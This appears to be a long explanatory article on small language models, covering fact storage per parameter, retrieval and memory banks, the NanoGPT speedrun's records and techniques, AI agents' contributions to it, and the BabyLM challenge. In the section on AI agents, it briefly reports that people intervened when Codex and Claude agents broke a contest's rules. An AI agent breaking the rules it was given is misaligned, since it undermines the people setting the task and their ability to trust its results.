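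The two figures measure different things. With random strings, every token counts as information, and the model only has to continue a sequence it has seen. With biographies, only the facts count, although the model also has to learn English sentences and connect a name with its attributes in any order. Morris and colleagues also repeated their data far more often. In a set of 100,000 sequences, the model saw each one about 20,000 times. Neither experiment shows how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between the figures. The 3.6 figure is closer to a measure of raw storage, while the figure of 2 is a better guide to how many usable facts a model can hold.

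Neither figure holds for every task and model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to a different task and different small transformers, and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

### 125 megabytes of facts

A model with 500 million parameters holds a billion bits of knowledge, or 125 megabytes, at 2 bits per parameter. Its parameters take up a gigabyte at two bytes each, eight times as much. A billion bits would be enough to describe about 20 million of the invented people, including their names.

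Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words after removing overlaps, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. By that estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of it, and a 500-million-parameter model could hold about a fourteenth of it. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how many independent facts a page of prose contains.

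A real model will store less than this. Most facts on the web appear far fewer than 1,000 times, and they are surrounded by text that isn't worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the facts appeared 100 times, but by only 1.3 if they appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page would work the same way. This is a good reason to filter or label a small model's training text, apart from any effect on reasoning.

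Compressing the finished model to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce the knowledge it could hold, but compressing it to 4 bits, a common choice for phones, cut its capacity to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. These results come from only one compression method, so others may do better.

### Rare facts

How often a real fact appears in training is hard to count. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) approximated it by counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were documents that mention Dante and Florence. In a sample checked by hand, about 60 percent of such documents were relevant to the question.

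The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when roughly 10 training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and over 55 percent when 10,000 did. Even on questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it scored over four times as high as the 560-million-parameter model.

People given background text did best on the questions with few relevant training documents, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first run, which is good evidence that those documents had made the model more accurate.

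Accuracy on rare facts improves slowly as models grow. "Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" extends the trend for BLOOM models to estimate the size needed to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. The paper gives 10^15 parameters in one place and 10^18 in another. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but a model of either size would be impractical.

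Mentions have to be counted separately for each fact. Li (2026) compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about their founding years in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Models averaged 30 percent on names and 26 percent on years for obscure ones, and 73 and 47 percent for prominent ones. Every text about a famous bridge names it, but only a few give the year it opened.

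### What current small models know

Li tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven tiers, from well known to very obscure. A question's tier depends on which of six reference models could answer it, and the easiest tier consists of questions that Qwen2.5-0.5B answered correctly. A model's overall score is its average across the seven tiers, in percent.

| Model | Overall | Tier 1 (easiest) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
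|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 12.5 | 48 | 23 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 14.3 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 28.4 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0 | 47 | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 14.1 | 46 | 42 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.4 | 81 | 48 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.0 | 98 | 79 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.5 | 98 | 98 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Across open models of all sizes, ten times as many parameters add about 16 points. Scores are noisier below a billion parameters. SmolLM2 360M got 18 percent on the most obscure tier, nearly as much as GPT-5.5 Pro's 22 percent, so lucky guesses probably account for part of its high total. Qwen3-0.6B solves most school word problems, yet its knowledge score is slightly below that of SmolLM2 135M, which solves almost none.

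Newer models don't seem to store facts more efficiently. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on factual questions rose by 0.13 points a month at a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Only a few of the 100 models have fewer than a billion parameters, and a model that declines to answer a factual question scores zero even if it has stored the fact. Still, the difference between the two trends is large, and it is consistent with the experiments on invented people, where changing the architecture barely affected the 2-bit limit.

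### The "cognitive core"

If reasoning can improve at a fixed size and factual memory can't, one response is to stop using a small model's parameters for facts. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes Karpathy's 2025 description of a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters "that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". The model would look facts up when it needed them. In an interview quoted in Gawronsky's *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, Karpathy, looking 20 years ahead, suggests that even a billion parameters might be enough for a productive conversation.

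In 2024 Karpathy explained why nobody could train such a model directly. Ordinary text has examples of thinking "entangled" with knowledge, so developers first need large models to rewrite it into a better form. Much of the synthetic data used since 2023 fits that description.

Goedecke argues in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that it is more practical for a model to look up some facts than to store them. A model asked to find the most important email in an inbox doesn't need parameters that store the order of the kings of England, but the device has to run them anyway. Searching for a short summary on the rare occasions when an email mentions a king would take far less computation.

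### A memory bank outside the model

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested a version of this in which the outside store is also made of parameters. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and kept dividing this way until they had 65,536 groups. They attached a block of parameters to each group at the levels they used. Given a question, the system finds the matching groups, fetches their blocks and adds them to the small model's layers. Their 160-million-parameter model fetches 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion.

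Training updates the small model on every document but updates each block only on documents about its topic, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite the facts in the block.

They also trained one generic block, the same size as the fetched memory, to use with every question, so that they could separate the benefit of fetching from that of extra parameters and training. The first group of tests below relies on particular facts. The second covers reading comprehension, predicting the last word of a passage, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Scores are averages, in percent.

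| Model | Facts: no memory | Facts: generic | Facts: fetched | Other: no memory | Other: generic | Other: fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| 410M | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4B | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Fetching the right block from the memory bank adds about 4 points on factual tests and less than 1 on the others. With the bank, the 160-million-parameter model nearly matches an ordinary 410-million-parameter model on facts, but it scores 3.6 points lower on the other tests despite having had twice as much training. The bank supplies knowledge, while most of the model's other abilities depend on the parameters that are always in use.

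The largest gains were on rare facts. When Pouransari and colleagues added a memory bank to the already trained Gemma 3 270M without changing the model's own parameters, its accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements rose from 1.7 to 49.2 percent. Its average on the factual tests rose by 3.9 points.

Moving facts out of the core model may also leave it more room for other skills. On the second group of tests, the 410-million-parameter model trained with a bank scored 55.5 percent using only the generic block, compared with 53.2 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. But the generic block adds 50 million parameters, which could explain some of the difference, and the researchers left improving the core model's reasoning to later work.

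None of these models is small if the bank is counted. A phone could keep the bank in slower storage and load only the blocks it needs, which would keep memory use and computation low, but the facts would still take up billions of parameters. The October 2026 record for training a GPT-2-class model, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), relies on a simpler outside store, a table of which tokens tend to follow which phrases.

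### Search results and documents

The more common approach is to search for a relevant document and put it in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that this helped most with rare facts. In Apple's tests, adding Wikipedia passages raised the 160-million-parameter model's factual average from 32.8 to 35.0 percent but slightly lowered its scores on the other tests. The memory bank raised the factual average to 38.4 percent. With the 410-million-parameter model, combining the two methods worked better than either alone. The models had not been trained to answer from documents, so a better document-search setup could narrow the gap.

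Retrieving the right document helps only if the model can use it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models with up to 7 billion parameters passages that were certain to contain the answer. The models failed to extract it 85 to 100 percent of the time, usually because they ignored the passage. Adding a passage also caused them to get 42 to 64 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong.

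Other results are much better. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) tested 17 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Russian questions with retrieved documents. The best, with 8 billion, scored 0.72 for correctness, close to GPT-5-mini, and one with 4 billion scored 0.71. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring methods, so the contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Kandpal and colleagues included worked examples with documents in their prompts, which may have helped their models use the text. *Noēsis* (2026) avoids the problem by using ordinary software to find the exact answer, so that a 2-billion-parameter model only has to report it. This works for questions the software's designers anticipated.

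A model that looks things up must also recognise when it needs to. In Li's results, SmolLM2 135M almost never declined to answer and gave wrong answers to 98 percent of the questions in the second-hardest tier. Qwen3-0.6B declined about a quarter of the easiest questions and 84 percent of those in the second-hardest tier. Some of the harder questions explicitly invited the model to say it didn't know, but too few to explain the whole increase. A model of this size can therefore tell, to some extent, which questions it can't answer, although Qwen3-0.6B was still wrong on 29 percent of the easiest questions.

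### Does reasoning need stored knowledge?

Goedecke doubts that anyone can fully separate reasoning from knowledge. People learn methods of reasoning from concrete cases, and removing those cases from a model might remove the methods too. Reasoning may also depend on broad concepts, such as "animal" rather than "dog", that larger models represent better.

The evidence so far suggests that reasoning can be partly separated from knowledge. The TinyStories models made simple inferences about cats and dogs with under 30 million parameters and almost no knowledge of the world, and Qwen3-0.6B does well at school mathematics but recalls facts very poorly. But both learned to reason in narrow areas where they had seen many examples. Looking up more facts would also not close the gap between the small and large Qwen 3.5 models on DROP, where the passage already supplies the facts.

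## 2024 to 2026: the race to train a GPT-2-class model quickly

Running Qwen3-0.6B takes little compute, but training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 40 percent as much as training GPT-3. Since 2024, a group of researchers and hobbyists has instead tried to reach a modest level of quality with as little training as possible. Their main contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, measures how quickly eight GPUs can train a model that matches a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 at predicting web text.

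The time to train a GPT-2-class model fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds in 2026. In October 2026 Brunborg reported a run of 6.7 seconds, but it is hard to compare with earlier runs because it depends on a lookup table built from 37 billion tokens of text.

### Rules and records

Researchers had trained language models under time limits before the speedrun. In 2021, Izsak and colleagues pretrained a BERT-like model in about a day, and Geiping and Goldstein's *Cramming* (2022) allowed one day on a single GPU. Both projects tried to get the best model they could in a fixed time, whereas the speedrun measures how long it takes to reach a fixed quality.

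The race started from Karpathy's May 2024 code for training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. Willison describes it as about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. Training took 90 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or 45 minutes on eight of the newer H100s.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Keller Jordan, 2024), the contest's code repository, requires each entry to train on eight H100s and reach a loss of 3.28 nats per token on a fixed sample of FineWeb. That loss is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Because results vary from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target at a significance level of 0.01.

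Contestants can change the network, the optimiser, the batch size and the sequence length, but not the text or the way it is split into tokens. In January 2025 one contestant finished in 2.77 minutes using a tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the usual size. Jordan listed this as a notable run outside the rules.

In November 2024 the rules also limited a model to 124 million active parameters per token, according to the copy in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*. The rules published in February 2025 no longer included this limit. The earlier rules still allowed large lookup tables, because a model uses only a few rows of a table for each token.

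The measured time includes training but not preparing the code. In February 2025, compiling the program for the first time took about five minutes, longer than the three-minute training run.

The table shows some of the nearly 100 records. The FLOP figures are 6ND estimates for a 124-million-parameter model, except for the last row, which gives an upper limit.

| Date | Time | Main change | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
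|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's code | 10 billion | 7.4 × 10^18 |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate, newer position signal | – | – |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimiser | – | – |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Newer network components | – | – |
| 8 November 2024 | 7.8 min | 16-bit activations | 1.7 billion | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention | – | – |
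| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 min | Smaller batches | 0.73 billion | 5.4 × 10^17 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | Many small changes | – | – |
| Between June and October 2026 | 67.6 s | Many small changes | – | – |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Large hashed n-gram table, more 8-bit arithmetic and other changes | – | – |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | Next-token hints | – | at most 1.1 × 10^17 |

Brunborg calls the 6.7-second run a world record, but it is unclear whether the contest's organisers have accepted it. The limit in the last row assumes that all eight GPUs ran for the whole 6.7 seconds at their peak 8-bit speed, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second each.

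### Fewer operations, mostly from known ideas

Most of the early gain came from training on less text, which required fewer arithmetic operations. By the end of January 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens nearly 14-fold, so the time per token had fallen by only about 9 percent. Contestants had written much faster code, but they had also added components that took extra time, which roughly cancelled out the speedup.

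METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026 by where the main idea came from, with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. The records came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times faster. Successive speedups multiply, so the product of the figures in the table is roughly 31.

| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
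| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× |

METR also rated how original each idea was. Its two lower categories, which include tuning settings and upgrading software, account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold gain, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The ratings involve judgement, and the record list leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much work each improvement took.

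METR cites estimates by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach of the progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Both conclude that the number of operations needed to train a model of this quality has fallen about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. In total, Whitfill estimates a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware, while Gundlach estimates about a 75-fold reduction in cost.

A rate of 1.6-fold a year is consistent with the contest's 31-fold gain in 22 months, although that gain is more than sixfold a year. The contestants began with a 2019 design and quickly added improvements that other researchers had made since. Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, a 31-fold gain is also about 1.6-fold a year. The contest's pace is therefore a poor guide to how fast the field finds new ideas.

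### Muon

After each batch of text, an optimiser updates the parameters using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each one would affect the loss. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon instead treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjusts the matrix as a whole. Each update has four steps:

1. It adds the new gradient G to a fading total of earlier gradients: M ← μM + G, where μ is slightly below 1. This total, called the momentum, smooths out differences between batches. Muon then combines it with G once more, to give the latest batch extra weight.
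2. It divides the result by its overall size to get a matrix X.
3. It orthogonalises X, which means making the update about equally strong in every direction.
4. It multiplies X by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

The third step is the unusual one. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If a few directions are much stronger than the rest, an ordinary update mostly changes the layer along those few and neglects what the others could teach it. Calculating the singular values directly would take too long, so Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which consists only of matrix multiplications. It repeats the following calculation five times:

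X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This keeps the directions the same and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The table shows how the strengths of two directions change from starting values of 0.9 and 0.01.

| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.754 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.046 | 1.093 |
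| 5 | 0.682 | 0.699 |

The first direction was 90 times as strong as the second, but after five rounds they differed by less than 3 percent. Jordan chose coefficients that raise weak directions as fast as possible. As a result, the final strengths vary between about 0.68 and 1.13 instead of settling at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly affected training.

Jordan estimates that Muon makes training about 1.5 times as data-efficient while adding less than 2 percent to the time. It also needs less memory than Adam. Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and two weeks later contestants saved another two minutes by dividing Muon's extra computation among the eight GPUs.

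Many details of the Muon optimiser came from an earlier speedrun for image classifiers. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who studied the theory of optimisers, had suggested the Newton–Schulz method. Later refinements saved much less time. Replacing Newton–Schulz with a more accurate procedure called Polar Express saved 0.4 seconds out of 149.

### Attention windows and low precision

In Karpathy's code, a model reads text in pieces of 1,024 tokens and compares each token with every earlier token in its piece. Tokens near the start of a piece are hard to predict because they have little context. Dividing the text into longer pieces leaves fewer such tokens, but the number of comparisons per piece grows with the square of its length. Going from 1,024 to about 64,000 tokens would require about 64 times as many comparisons per token.

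In November 2024 a contestant made this change practical with FlexAttention, a new tool in the PyTorch library. FlexAttention lets programmers specify which pairs of tokens to compare and skips the rest, so each token can be compared with only a limited window of earlier tokens in a much longer piece of text. The record fell by 30 percent, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. METR considers this a fairly shallow contribution because most of the ingenuity was in the library.

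Five days later another contestant cut the time to 4.66 minutes by starting with a small attention window and widening it during training. Early in training, a model is still learning which words tend to appear together, so it loses little by ignoring distant text. By January 2025 the record-holding model used long windows in some layers and short ones in others, an idea from Google's Gemma 2.

Contestants also saved time by using lower-precision arithmetic. An H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the usual 8-bit format has only eight evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2, so it rounds 1.30 to 1.25. In January 2025 a contestant used this format for the output layer, which accounts for nearly a third of the arithmetic in a model of this size. Together with two smaller changes, this cut the record from 3.4 to 3.14 minutes. In 2026 contestants extended 8-bit arithmetic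 to most of the network. One entry that did this and also shrank part of the attention layers cut the record from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds.

Rounding makes each update faster but slightly worse, so it helps only if the added speed makes up for the loss in quality. Karpathy's later project nanochat has the same trade-off. According to its documentation on Mintlify, training with 16-bit numbers produces a slightly stronger model, but 8-bit training reaches a given score sooner.

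### Hashed n-gram embeddings

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An ordinary embedding table has one row of numbers for each token, so the model's layers have to compute the different meaning "York" has after "New". A table with a row for each pair of tokens could store that meaning directly. But GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form about 2.5 billion pairs, and at 768 numbers per row the table would have 1.9 trillion parameters.

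Hashing avoids this by using a simple formula to turn each pair into a row number in a table of manageable size. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a row, but this does little harm because most pairs are rare. Training adjusts the rows like any other parameters. In early 2026 a contestant added such a table, feeding its output into every layer, and cut the record from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. METR rates it among the deeper ideas and traces it to a 2017 method for hashing embeddings and to Engram, a lookup system from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

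The same approach now appears in much larger models. In *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, Kellogg (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen4 reads from a table of 20.5 billion parameters in addition to its 35 billion main parameters. When the model reaches "City" in "New York City", it looks up both "York City" and "New York City". It hashes each phrase in eight different ways, so two phrases are unlikely to share all their rows. The model joins the resulting 16 rows of 128 numbers into a list of 2,048 and feeds it into attention. The table can stay in ordinary memory or on a disk because the model needs so few rows at a time. Kellogg sees this as a step towards Karpathy's "cognitive core".

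Such tables grew quickly in the speedrun. The 39.9-second record used one with 84.6 million rows. Even with one number per row, the table would have more than two-thirds as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. That record also introduced a new set of optimisers and a shallower network, among other changes, so it isn't clear how much of its 41 percent gain came from the table.

### The 6.7-second run

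Brunborg went further and gave the model text to copy, because small models are bad at memorizing passages that appear only a few times in their training data, and a run lasting seconds covers very little text. The CPUs had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of training text. At each position, the model receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns during training how much weight to give them.

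The hints are most reliable when a long sequence has appeared before. The test sample includes passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and the Book of Revelation, and a NASA explanation of the Earth's radiation belts. Each appears one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On these passages, a model trained without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 nats, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-setting model. But most of the total improvement comes from more ordinary text, such as short stock phrases, birthday wishes and advertisements.

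A few easy tokens can lower the average loss considerably. If hints reduced the loss on one token in ten from 4 nats to 0.1, the average would fall by 0.39 nats, even if the network predicted the other tokens no better than before.

FineWeb suits this method well because its developers removed duplicates only within each snapshot of the web. A passage that stayed online for years can therefore appear in several snapshots, with one copy in the test sample and others in the table.

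Researchers already knew that looking up phrases helps. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a system that finds the longest recent sequence that also occurs in a huge collection of text, and predicts whatever came next there. It guesses the next token correctly 47 percent of the time without a neural network, and combining its predictions with a neural model's greatly lowers that model's perplexity. Brunborg's contribution was to build the table fast enough for a contest measured in seconds, and to train a model that uses it.

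The run fits the contest's aim as Jordan defines it. An entry can use any valid probability model, but it must assign a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the test sample. A network with a table of phrases can be as valid as a network alone. It is less clear whether the run follows the rule against changing the training data, because the table draws on far more text than the network trains on.

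The combined system predicts web text much better for its training time; the best run without the hints took six times as long. But this is poor evidence that the network itself has improved. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss do about equally well on other tests, but they compared ordinary networks trained on the same mix of text. Apple's memory bank is a closer comparison, and it helped mainly on factual tests. A table of phrases would probably not help much with a word problem whose numbers have never appeared together before.

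Earlier contestants had also tuned their models to the measurement. One record-setting run in 2026 ruled out impossible token sequences only during the final test, which lowered the loss without teaching the model anything. That saved a quarter of a second, whereas the hints saved more than 33 seconds.

The run also doesn't lower the minimum amount of data that a model needs. In 6.7 seconds, a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 could train on at most about 140 million tokens, a seventieth of what Karpathy used. But the system reaches its score by drawing on 37 billion tokens, nearly four times Karpathy's total and about 50 times the amount used in the three-minute record. At two bytes per token, that text alone takes up 74 GB, compared with a quarter of a gigabyte for the parameters of the smallest GPT-2. The three-minute run on 0.73 billion tokens is better evidence of how little text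 a model can learn from, and contests that fix the amount of data address that question more directly.

### nanochat and the cost of GPT-2

The speedrun's target is the smallest GPT-2. Karpathy's nanochat project has a leaderboard for matching the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. The leaderboard uses CORE, a score that combines 22 tests, including science and exam questions, so a contestant can't win by lowering the loss alone. The largest GPT-2 scored 0.256525.

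Willison (2026) reports that in January 2026 Karpathy beat this score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, and credits many of the latest improvements to the speedrun.

The 2.5-fold rate is higher than the 1.6-fold estimate because it includes cheaper and faster hardware. It also reflects better training text, since Karpathy could use the filtered datasets of the 2020s. The 600-fold figure is therefore a fair measure of what someone would save today, but it overstates progress in training methods.

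The run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about half of OpenAI's estimate for GPT-1 in 2018. Mintlify recommends about 8 to 10 training tokens per parameter for this target, well below the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, the 6ND estimate implies roughly 830 to 940 million parameters in the parts of the model that do arithmetic, and about 8 billion tokens. A model can therefore match GPT-2's general abilities while being a good deal smaller and without training on trillions of tokens.

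GPT-2's abilities are modest, however, and going beyond them soon becomes more expensive. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, a project inspired by nanochat, Vergnes (2026) worked alone in the evenings and trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours, using eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. The run cost nearly 14 times as much as Karpathy's and scored 0.38 on CORE, compared with about 0.26 for his. Vergnes's table also lists a larger nanochat model that cost about the same, roughly $1,000, and scored 0.31.

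### What works in larger models

Muon is the clearest example of an idea that moved from the contest to large models. According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models of 2025, both used it. Training each of those models took millions of times as much compute as a speedrun entry, so even a modest gain in efficiency saves a large amount of compute.

The contest's combined methods also worked at ten times the original size. In October 2024 Jordan scaled the code behind the then-current record up to 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier reproduction.

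Jordan also expects some methods to fail at larger sizes, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. One example is softcapping, which limits the scores for possible next tokens to a fixed range so that the model can't become too confident. Lowering the cap from 30 to 15 cut the record time by 5 percent. The limit may help in a short run because the model has no time to learn from data to be less confident, while in a long run it may only make the model less flexible. Softcapping came from Gemma 2, though, so the basic method does work in models larger than GPT-2.

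METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. A contest with a fixed target can't reward this property. It favours anything that works at 124 million parameters, including settings that suit only this size and these GPUs.

Ranking models by training time can also favour designs with mature software. BlinkDL adapted the contest's code to RWKV-7, a recurrent network with 124 million parameters. It reached the target loss in 3,200 updates, about as many as the transformer needed in the 7.8-minute record, so it learned about as much from each update but could not compete on time. BlinkDL described the code as inefficient and asked for help speeding it up. Olmicro's developers have since shown that recurrent layers are practical in small models.

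### AI agents in the contest

The speedrun is a useful test of whether AI can do AI research, because it has a clear score and a detailed public history of human work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned that history into 19 tasks. In each task, an AI agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a paper-style description. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

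By April 2026 the official history credited AI agents with a share in four records:

| System | Improvement | Record before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Division of work among GPUs, control of skip connections | 159.4 s → 157.5 s |
| Locus | Faster code for calculating the loss | 106.9 s → 105.9 s |
| Aster | Better use of GPU memory | 92.1 s → 91.7 s |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter sequences early in training | 91.0 s → 89.8 s |

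Together these made training about 4 percent faster, out of an 85 percent speedup over the same period. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate but doesn't consider this strong evidence that agents are worse than people at finding deep ideas, since most human records at that stage were similar. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Each record has a human co-author, and METR could not determine how much the people directed the work, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used.

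A later AI research system, from the company Recursive, made a larger single improvement. Wang (2026) reported in June that it had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds. Brunborg's list of records doesn't include a time of 77.3 seconds and goes from 79.2 to 76.3 seconds at about that point.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested agents on a related contest that focuses on the optimiser and counts training steps instead of seconds. When the company asked Codex and Claude, coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, to find new methods, neither improved on the starting point. They did better in later rounds, when they could build on their earlier work. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also when the agents broke the rules or spent too long on one method.

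Prime Intellect then ran a larger test without human help, which it describes in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. It gave 18 models a total of 153 runs and measured how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each one closed. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
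|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |

Fable 5's full run lasted 8.7 days. After the first 24 hours it had reached 3,010 steps, about 41 percent of the way to the human record. The agent program also affected results. Kimi K3 closed 52 percent of the gap when run in Prime Intellect's own program and 46 percent when run in Kimi's. None of the models matched the best human result, but people could build on one another's records, while each agent worked alone.

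## Learning from little text: experiments with fixed data or fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun limits training time, so we can learn little from its records about how much text or how many parameters a model needs. Other contests limit text or model size. BabyLM allows 10 or 100 million words of text, the NanoGPT Slowrun allows 100 million tokens, and OpenAI's Parameter Golf allows a file of 16 megabytes. With only 100 million tokens of training text, some Slowrun entries learned to predict web text about as well as the smallest GPT-2, but they had more than a billion parameters. The best Parameter Golf models reached a similar level in 16 megabytes, and their training text was limited only by how much they could process in ten minutes.

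### BabyLM

The first BabyLM challenge based its data limits on how many words children hear. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) cites research that puts this at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The main track therefore allowed 100 million words. The smaller track allowed 10 million, which a child hears in about one and a half to five years.

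*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children and still do worse than people on many tests. The ratio is even higher for recent small models. Based on the training settings of one BabyLM baseline, 100 million words is about 160 million tokens, and Qwen3-0.6B trained on more than 200,000 times that number of tokens.

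The text only partly resembles what children hear. In the first corpus, film subtitles made up 31 percent of the words, the two versions of Wikipedia 25 percent, and child-directed speech 5 percent. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) classes 39 percent of that corpus as developmentally plausible. By 2026 the organisers had raised the share of child-directed speech to 28 percent and dropped the standard Wikipedia. Participants can also use their own text, within the word limit.

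At first, entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. In the 2024 round, entries that used more compute tended to do better, which favoured well-funded groups. Since 2025 the organisers have limited the total number of words used in training, including repeats, to 1 billion in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one, or about ten passes through the text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, add that children do not hear every sentence hundreds of times.

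The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combines the training tasks of GPT and BERT. It shifts BERT's task by one position, so that the model always outputs its prediction for a token at the preceding position. This lets a single network learn both tasks.

The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline for the 2025 round, with about 120 million parameters for the main track and 31 million for the smaller track. The larger version took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, a sixth of the compute used in Karpathy's GPT-2 run.

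*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entries beat the baselines in the 10-million-word track and in a new track where models learned from a teacher's feedback, but it reports no such success in the 100-million-word track. The winners included a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token; a diffusion model, which learns to restore corrupted text; and an entry that used reinforcement learning. Many participants tried curriculum learning, which usually means presenting easier text first, but new architectures and training tasks worked better.

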